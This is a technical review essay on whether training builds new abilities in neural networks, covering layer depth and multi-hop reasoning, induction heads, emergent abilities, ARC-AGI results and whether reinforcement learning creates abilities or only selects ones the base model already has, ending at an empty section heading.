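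Gradient descent can build longer chains if the training data require them. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The models learned to answer in a single forward pass. The number of layers they needed grew linearly with the number of hops, so these networks used extra layers for extra steps. But the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. In a hypothetical case where each extra hop required ten times as much data, four hops would need a hundred times as much as two. Training on easier questions first reduced the data requirement but didn't eliminate it.

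General text seems to provide very little of this kind of practice. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave birth years for three people, stated which of them shared a birth year with each of three more people, and asked when one of the added people was born. None of the models reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The task needed only two lookups in a row, so the models had far more layers than it required. Different wordings and several changes of architecture didn't help.

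Later models still have this problem. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 quickly fell to chance on three logical problems with its reasoning switched off, but was nearly perfect with it on. One of the problems was to decide which of two symbols appears more often. A single pass can in theory do this, so fixed depth doesn't explain that failure. Models that can't write out their reasoning do much better on some other tests. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), models limited to writing 32 tokens scored 68–95% on two multiple-choice benchmarks. These studies used different questions, so they don't show whether hidden reasoning has become longer from one generation of models to the next.

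### A thousand layers and a wall

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals, using networks of 4 to 1,024 layers. Most work in reinforcement learning uses 2 to 5. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by a factor of 2 to 5 in tasks with a robotic arm, more than 20 in long mazes and more than 50 in tasks with a humanoid body.

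Performance often improved in jumps as the networks got deeper. With 4 layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In a maze with a wall between the humanoid and its goal, networks of 64 layers still struggled, but with 256 layers the humanoid learned to vault over the wall. Adding width helped less than adding depth. A network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 2,048 units.

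One network learned to tell which future states belonged to the same run as the current state and action, and another learned to choose actions that make the goal likely. This objective differs from next-token prediction. Judging whether a distant state is reachable requires some knowledge of the routes between places. In one maze, a wall forced the agent to start by moving away from the goal. A 4-layer network apparently ignored the wall and judged progress by straight-line distance, while a 64-layer network had learned the shape of the maze. Deep networks also sometimes reached goals 6 units away after training only on pairs of points at most 3 units apart.

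Performance stopped improving at 4 layers with temporal-difference methods, which train a network's estimates of future reward to agree with its own later estimates. The architecture was a plain stack of layers without attention, but it also used layer normalisation and running totals, so those two features do not by themselves prevent a network from benefiting from depth.

The data mattered as well, because better agents explore more and so collect better experience. To separate this from the effect of depth on learning, Wang and colleagues had one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Extra depth also helped little or not at all when the agents learned from a fixed dataset.

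The study measured behaviour, so it doesn't prove that the deep networks ran longer computations. Averaging could produce a more accurate estimate of distance, which might be enough for an agent to vault instead of fall. But the maze results are hard to explain that way, since averaging many straight-line distances would not reveal a wall.

### Using the same layers again

A model may retrieve an intermediate fact in too late a layer to look up the next one. A looped network, which repeats its layers, would help in that case, because on the next pass the model could again use the lower layers and whatever they store.

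Csordás and colleagues compared standard transformers with MoEUT, a design that shares layers in this way, on generated mathematics problems. All the models had 244 million parameters. Some were trained to predict the whole text and others only the answers. MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformer, and both used more with answer-only training. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT was right 63% of the time after answer-only training and 36% after whole-text training. The standard transformer scored 48% and 41%, so sharing layers improved accuracy only with answer-only training.

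All the models trained from scratch on this data, including the standard transformers, used more depth for later steps of a calculation. A Llama model fine-tuned on similar problems mostly did not. The detailed analysis covered only four examples, but it suggests that an ordinary transformer can learn to use its depth when its training consists of problems that need it, and that the way a model uses depth after pretraining is hard to change later.

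### Why pretrained models leave depth unused

A general limit of gradient descent would best support speck1447's view, but the evidence is against such a limit. The models that Yao and colleagues trained used more layers for longer chains, and so did the small transformers trained only on mathematics. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that networks make more use of their depth when they start shallow and gain layers during training. However, the data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, which could put long hidden chains out of practical reach, much as a circuit that is useless until it is complete would be.

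The architecture is part of the cause. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found in controlled experiments that deeper Pre-LN models use their layers less effectively. But correcting the growth of the running total of layer outputs has lowered the loss more reliably than it has increased the use of depth, and new architectures did not fix the failure on the two-step birthday question.

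The explanation that fits the most results is that the training data rarely requires long computations. It explains why an 8-billion-parameter model fails at two lookups that a tiny network could perform, and why standard transformers use more depth after training on mathematics alone. Most tokens in ordinary text need only a short computation, and a network can lower its loss on all of them by averaging. The best test would be to pretrain two identical large models, one on ordinary text and one on text with many more problems whose steps are not shown, and then measure how both use their layers. If the second model used its depth, speck1447's intuition would apply to ordinary pretraining but not to gradient descent in general.

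Language models also have less need for depth because a chain of thought lets them carry out longer computations without it. GPT-5.2 solved the logical problems by writing a number of tokens roughly proportional to their size, each from a pass of the same fixed depth. Training on text with the steps written out may even reduce the pressure to learn deep circuits, since each line follows from the previous one by a short computation. But as Csordás and colleagues point out, a model that learns from text won't learn to write out steps that people leave out, such as the arithmetic behind a published result. Unused depth is therefore most likely to matter for abilities whose intermediate steps people seldom write down.

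## Abilities that appear only above a certain scale

Some circuits need a second layer, and one of them, the induction head, is the clearest known case of an ability that the smallest networks never acquire. A one-layer transformer learns very little from the text in its context, but a two-layer transformer can form an induction head, which copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. (A head is one of several units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer.) The first layer marks each token with the one before it, and the second uses those marks to find what to copy, as in the two-layer circuit that Singh and colleagues studied.

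Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference was below 0.15 early in training, then rose quickly to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. At 0.4, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early in it. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared, and worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

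Beyond two layers, size made little difference to the score, which settled near 0.4 in models of many sizes. Large models reached that score after 1–2% of their training. So the thresholds are two layers and a few billion tokens, both tiny by current standards.

One-layer models fail to learn from context because of their architecture. When Olsson and colleagues let each head combine information about a token with information about the previous one, one-layer models succeeded. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads at test time removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each, and some other mechanism may have formed in the same period.

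The jump does not seem to need help from other circuits. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal transformer whose behaviour depends on 19 quantities. Three of them grew large during training and together formed an induction head. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly sooner. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to label an item using two labelled examples in its input. It first learned to guess between the two examples' labels, and then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%.

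### Learning tasks instead of remembering them

Induction heads copy, but some small transformers acquire a more general ability, a procedure for learning tasks that were not in their training data. They acquire it only when that data includes enough different tasks.

Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of weights that turns an input into a number, and the network has to predict the number for a new input after seeing a few examples. If training uses only $M$ tasks, the best possible predictor for those tasks compares the examples with each one and averages their answers:

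$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,(w_i \cdot x), \qquad p_i \propto e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of weights for task $i$, $x$ is the new input, $E_i$ is the total squared error of $w_i$ on the examples, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in those examples. This predictor is useless on a task far from all $M$ tasks, because it can only combine those tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved much like this predictor and failed on new tasks. With enough training tasks, around 2,900 for a small transformer, it could solve new ones. Above that number, the small transformer's learning curves looked like those of a model trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. Training for two million steps instead of 500,000 changed the curves little.

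Above the threshold, the network's solution was no longer optimal for its training tasks. A perfect optimiser would have kept to the list of known tasks, however long it grew. The general procedure therefore appeared because training fell short of the optimum. This is a reason not to assume that better optimisation always brings more general abilities.

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch et al., 2022) found that model size also matters. Kirsch and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn from datasets significantly different from those it was trained on. As they increased the number of tasks or the size of the model, it went from memorising tasks, to recognising which known task it faced, to learning unfamiliar ones. This is the closest experimental match to the LessWrong commenter's argument, because gradient descent found a learning algorithm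 that it had not found in smaller runs.

If its training tasks are varied enough, a network may skip memorisation. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), each task was a random process in which the next state depends on the current one. The network memorised the processes when there were few, but when there were many it went straight to a general method, counting how often each state followed another in its input. Memorisation therefore did not first reduce the error that the general circuit learns from.

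In each of these experiments, all the tasks were of one kind, so a single method worked for thousands of them. Ordinary text easily contains thousands of passages where in-context learning helps. But if a component helps with only a few dozen known problems, such as working out the founding idea of a new science, there may be too little training data to reach the threshold at any model size. In-context learning can also fade if a network trains long enough on tasks it can memorise.

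### Sudden jumps and scoring rules

Language models seemed to show the same pattern on a much larger scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, such as multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation. They argued that nobody could predict these emergent abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

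Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring rule. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, measures such as exact match jump, while the probability of each token improves smoothly on the same tasks. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that an answer of $n$ tokens earns credit only if every token is right. The score is then $p^n$:

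| Accuracy per token | Score on 5-token answers | Score on 20-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

If an answer counts only when all 20 of its tokens are correct, a model with 70% accuracy per token would probably get none of a hundred questions right, and an evaluator might report that it lacked the ability. Raising accuracy to 99% per token would bring the score to about 82%, and nothing new has to form inside the network for that to happen. The same arithmetic applies to any job with many steps, so larger models can become useful for long tasks without gaining a new component.

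Schaeffer's reply applies only where a finer score was already rising. On parity, a network's answers don't improve until it has nearly finished learning, so scoring them differently wouldn't reveal its progress. A smooth curve also doesn't show that the component was present from the start. In multiplication, a model can raise its accuracy per digit by learning the last digit and estimating the first, yet still have no method for the digits in between. To show that a component is absent, a test needs questions on which such partial methods score no points.

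Some jumps also remain when performance is measured differently, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute. One cause is chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small transformers of each size on addition, changing only the random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then tested the models on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models did either well or badly, with few in between. Depending on which seeds the researchers plotted, the ability could appear gradually or suddenly as size increased.

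In that case, size changes the odds that a model acquires the ability. If 5% of small models and 60% of large ones acquired a component, someone who trained one model of each size would probably see either a sharp threshold or no ability at all. Even someone who trained twenty small models would have a 36% chance of never seeing it. Extra width similarly improved the odds of learning parity. A company that trains one very large model tries only one random seed, so a component missing from that model might have appeared with another seed.

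Training data can also move or remove a threshold. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports how well models predict line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width, which requires tracking the current line's length. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 36.1% at 160 million parameters to 63.8% at 410 million, then barely improved in larger models. But this ability doesn't depend on parameter count alone. GPT-2's largest version, with nearly four times as many parameters as the 410-million Pythia model, reached only 19.7%, probably because its training data contained less text with regular line breaks.

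### A workspace that training built

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) found something closer to a component of cognition in Claude models, which have a structure similar to a global workspace even though nobody designed one. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work separately, and that information becomes available for reasoning and speech when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Engineers had already proposed building such a workspace into neural networks.

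Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a token's vector in a middle layer affects the final layer, both at that token and at later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and the average is over positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and decoding the result as if it came from the last layer gives a list of words the model is ready to use, whether or not it writes them.

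When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 each ranked highest in turn at successively later layers, so the network does some calculations in sequence within a single pass. These word directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the vectors. When the researchers suppressed the strongest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero.

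It is unknown whether this structure needs scale. Gurnee and colleagues found it in a base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining only, so predicting text is enough to produce it. They don't know how early in pretraining it appears, or whether smaller models have a weaker version or none. Swapping the hidden middle step redirected the answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. This is a modest sign that the effect grows with model size and then levels off, but all three are substantial commercial models, so the results don't show whether small models have the structure.

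Results on open models don't settle whether a global workspace appears only above a certain scale. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6, which has 27 billion parameters. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens failed at every setting on that much smaller model. An older, simpler method did far better on GPT-2, so the problem may be the lens rather than the model. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for examining networks, offers the lens for a dozen open models and warns that it is easy to make the swaps too strong in smaller ones.

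Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, suggest why models of different sizes are difficult to compare. They show that the lens favours directions in which small changes grow from layer to layer and have similar effects across tokens and contexts. A small model might hold the same information as a large one in directions without those properties, and the lens would then miss it.

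Even so, gradient descent produced much of the function of a shared workspace from next-token prediction, which counts against sceptics who might have expected engineers to design such a component by hand. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, agree in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the workspace emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. They also list what the models still lack that people have, including a body, a lasting memory of events and self-sustaining activity.

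### The record on ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure the ability to solve new kinds of problems, which he thought AI lacked. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the rules more complex. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

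| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Icecuber, contest winner | 17.0% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI o3, early version | 87.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI o3, medium effort | 53.0% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI o3, medium effort | 3.0% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.0% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best frontier model | 0.5% |
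| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The contest entries had tight compute limits, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5% on that test as noise. By that standard, no model had shown any ability on it as of May 2025.

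ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many actions a player takes to finish each level, compared with people playing it for the first time (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A model can therefore finish some levels and still score close to zero.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), from the test's designers, says that ARC-AGI-3 would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning, memory and working out a goal. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded from low scores on a preview that even systems good at static puzzles could not learn on their own. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions used for every model. The way companies now train models can therefore overcome whatever kept the scores near zero in March.

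ARC-AGI-3 scores may partly reflect the harness, the program that passes a model the state of the game and returns its moves, rather than the model itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

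The same change of harness raised Astra's score to 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the other, with identical weights. Someone who saw only the 17.5% might have concluded that the model could not explore or plan. The fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%, still a very large rise, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

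Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games. In the harness that preserves reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. Astra used its own shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next.

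ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules and a definite end, and success in them may not carry over to open-ended work. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar objection to o3's result on the first test, arguing that the result did not make o3 an AGI and questioning whether such puzzles are a suitable measure of intelligence. The objection is reasonable, but it also weakens low ARC-AGI scores as evidence that a model was missing a component of general intelligence.

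### Larger pretraining or better methods

Results on ARC-AGI-1 suggest that this rise did not come from scale. Language models grew enormously in the five years after 2019 (GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2), yet *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that scores on the test stayed below 20% until 2024. Much of that year's progress came from two new methods. One searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, and the other, test-time training, adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle before it answers. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that these methods raised the best score on the contest's private questions from 33% to 55.5%.

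Models trained to reason at length then scored even higher. They started from large pretrained models, and the new training might have achieved little with small ones. Pretraining may have supplied the necessary parts, which later methods then put to use, or the later methods may have built something new.

Astra doesn't help separate the effects of size and later training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Separating the effects would require applying Astra's later training to a much smaller pretrained model, and an older training recipe to Astra's pretrained model. If the small model still failed with plenty of training and a good harness, size would be the likely cause. The comparisons that isolate size, such as those by Kirsch and colleagues and within the Pythia family, involve far simpler abilities.

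### What critics still call missing

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, describes several prominent researchers who have left large companies to build alternatives. They disagree about what is missing.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the missing part of cognition is a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. His new company, AMI Labs, wants systems to learn one mainly from sights, sounds and action rather than text. The evidence on whether language models already have world models is mixed. A small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello learned to predict moves well and formed an internal representation of the board. Another learned to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, but the map implied by its internal workings contained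 impossible routes.

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, thinks the missing part is learning from experience. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to train systems through trial and error without human data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the "age of scaling" is over and that progress again depends on research.

Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, doubts that language models can invent truly new concepts. He compares them to a net that always has some small holes, however densely it is woven. He thinks people keep changing the network of concepts they think with, while a language model's weights stay fixed after training. His company's early demonstration was a strong, flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. It is weak support for his view, because Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's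 writer and editor gave it the same problem, and scientists had been publishing such designs for decades.

The complaint about fixed weights, which Byrnes also made about GPT-3, is the argument for continual learning, the ability to keep learning from work and experience over months. Dehaene and Naccache's point about lasting memory is closely related. Astra's notes and earlier reasoning partly made up for the lack of this ability during a game, but mastering a new profession would take much longer than a game. More pretraining alone wouldn't remove the limitation, because developers freeze the weights whatever the model's size.

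Critics also say that AI needs far too much data. Transformer's writer learned to drive in 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's distance. But the comparison leaves out what the writer already knew from evolution and childhood about moving through the world. Once trained, Astra needed less experience with a new game than most people did. It is therefore more accurate to say that models need too much data to become fast learners than to say that they cannot learn from a few examples.

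Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation". He also sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

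## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or selects existing ones

Many of the models that raised scores on ARC-AGI had learned to reason at length, largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some researchers think this training can build abilities that pretraining left out. Others think it only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, in which case no amount of it would supply a component that pretraining had missed.

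### One step of training

In a training step, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of the tokens in attempts with a negative $A_i$. If two of eight attempts succeed, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every $A_i$ is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. The same happens if all eight succeed.

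If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $G$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^G$. With 64 attempts, that is 47% for a success rate of 1 in 100, 6% for 1 in 1,000 and about 0.6% for 1 in 10,000. In the last case, it takes an average of 157 groups of 64 attempts to get one with any success. The difficulty is in finding a success, since the algorithm learns a lot from the ones it finds. A single success among 64 attempts scores 7.9, against −0.13 for each failure.

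Rare successes also give training curves a misleading shape. Suppose that one adjustable number $z$ controls the success rate through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and that training uses the plain rewards. The slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, which is close to $p$ when $p$ is small. An average update therefore moves $z$ roughly in proportion to $p$, and changes $p$ roughly in proportion to $p^2$. A model that starts at 1 in 10,000 then spends about 90% of its updates getting to 1 in 1,000, 9% getting to 1 in 100, and 1% on nearly all the remaining improvement. On a graph this looks like a long failure followed by a sudden discovery, although the same process operated throughout.

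### What the base model covers

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turned the signal limit into a theorem. It depends on how well the base model, the one that reinforcement learning starts from, covers good answers. Let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*(y|x)$ the probability that the best trained model would give it. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

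$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

If the best model would give a certain answer half the time and the base model gives it once in ten million attempts, $C$ is at least five million. The number of answers $T$ that any algorithm of the kind they study has to generate is then, up to a constant, at least

$$T \gtrsim \min\left\{C,\; e^{R/\beta}\right\}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. With a strong penalty, even the best model stays close to the base model. For example, if $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, no answer can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was.

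The bound applies to how many answers a model generates, not how many are checked. Foster and colleagues also describe an algorithm that needs relatively few checks, which helps when checking takes a lot of time or money, but it still has to generate enough answers to satisfy the bound. Their theorem covers a simple family of models that includes a language model in which only the last layer is trained. Real training usually changes all the layers, so training on one problem can change how the model handles another.

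### Base models with many attempts

If reinforcement learning only selects, a base model should be able to solve the same problems as its trained version when it gets enough attempts. The usual test is pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To reduce noise, researchers generate a larger number $n$ of attempts at each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

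$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average of } 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ all fail. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using problems in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school problems to AIME, an American competition. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.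 The pattern was the same for programming and problems with pictures.

They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training. The scores below are percentages:

| Updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
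| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on new problems when it had one attempt at each, but slowly lowered the score when it had 256 attempts. After update 150, most of the improvement was on the training problems, which suggests that the model was increasingly fitting those problems.

A model can improve on average and still solve fewer problems because training concentrates its attempts. If a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and a trained version solves one 60% of the time and the other never, the trained model has the better pass@1, 30% against 5%, but the base model will almost certainly solve both given 256 attempts. The result was similar on the 30 AIME problems of 2024, where the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

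*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance across several benchmarks, where more questions lost a verified success than gained one. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small Qwen model newly solved 29 grade-school problems after training. Its base version solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though the problems were easy.

Some habits that people associate with trained reasoning models also appear in base models. In one AIME answer that Yue and colleagues reproduce, a base model calculated that a negative number of residents owned all four items, noted that this was impossible, and started again until it got the right answer. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), one study found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such habits, and another recovered much of the benefit of training by starting the base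 model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright".

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the score at every number of attempts. The small network could therefore represent solutions that it had not been finding, and was limited by its search.

### Lucky guesses and vanishing probabilities

When $k$ is large, a model can get credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

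Yue and colleagues checked whether base models were reaching correct answers by luck. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On the grade-school benchmark, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. On AIME, they first removed 12 problems that looked easy to guess, and the base model still overtook the trained one. For the hardest of the remaining problems, they found valid reasoning in five of six clear cases. Guessing also can't explain the results in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. So luck inflates base models' scores somewhat, but it is probably not the main reason they catch up.

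Another possible explanation is that training reduces variety, so the model tends to repeat the same answer. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's outputs to match the base model's, the trained model improved a little, but the base model still did better at large $k$.

Success at large $k$ is harder to interpret. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would produce every proof and every program. If "the base model could already do it" means only that the probability is above zero, the statement is uninformative because it is true of everything. Yue and colleagues accept this point but argue that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run.

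Their argument works for those problems, but not for successes that happen once in ten million attempts. To use such an ability, someone would have to generate about ten million answers and recognise the right one, so for practical purposes the model lacks it. Training that raised the rate to one half would create a useful ability, even though every update only reweighted what the model already produced. Similarly, natural selection only makes existing variants more common, but new mutations then arise in organisms that already carry the earlier ones.

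Reinforcement learning could accumulate improvements in the same way. If a solution needs five skills and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each skill to 90%, it solves the problem 59% of the time, even if it has never practised the full problem. This calculation assumes that a model with the separate skills will also combine them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument and concludes that training on sub-tasks the model can solve builds chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

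### Problems that no attempt solved

The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues is to find problems that the base model cannot solve and train on those. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that training can extend what a model can do. ProRL's gains came on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model had done badly. Sun and colleagues criticize this kind of evidence because it often comes from training on large mixtures of problems, so nobody can tell how a new strategy arose. Four researchers worked on both ProRL and the study by Wu and colleagues, which is on the other side of the debate.

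Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test, called DELTA. Part of it comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players design a factory that reads each robot's coloured tape and accepts or rejects the robot. The researchers invented a text notation for these factories, so no pretraining data could contain solutions written in it. In one family of problems, the factory had to accept robots whose tape contained a given sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

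Ordinary training, which rewarded the model only for passing every test, made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. Scores rose for about 100 updates and levelled off, but the model produced almost no complete solutions. When the researchers switched back to the strict reward, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then climbed quickly to nearly 100%.

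DELTA controls for memorised solutions much better than studies on public mathematics problems do, and its base model starts with a success rate close to zero. The model failed all 128 attempts on each of 100 test problems, which makes 12,800 failures, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. It might still have solved some problems with a million attempts. The sudden climb during training doesn't show that a new kind of learning began, because the simple calculation with $p^2$ produces the same curve. But for any realistic number of attempts, training produced an ability that the base model did not have.

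The model may already have had the ingredients, since it could write programs and its instructions explained the notation. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, training with partial credit produced no complete solutions. In another part of DELTA, the model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate effects, such as a moving box or gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before. But it stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of insight, such as recognising starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

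### Putting known skills together

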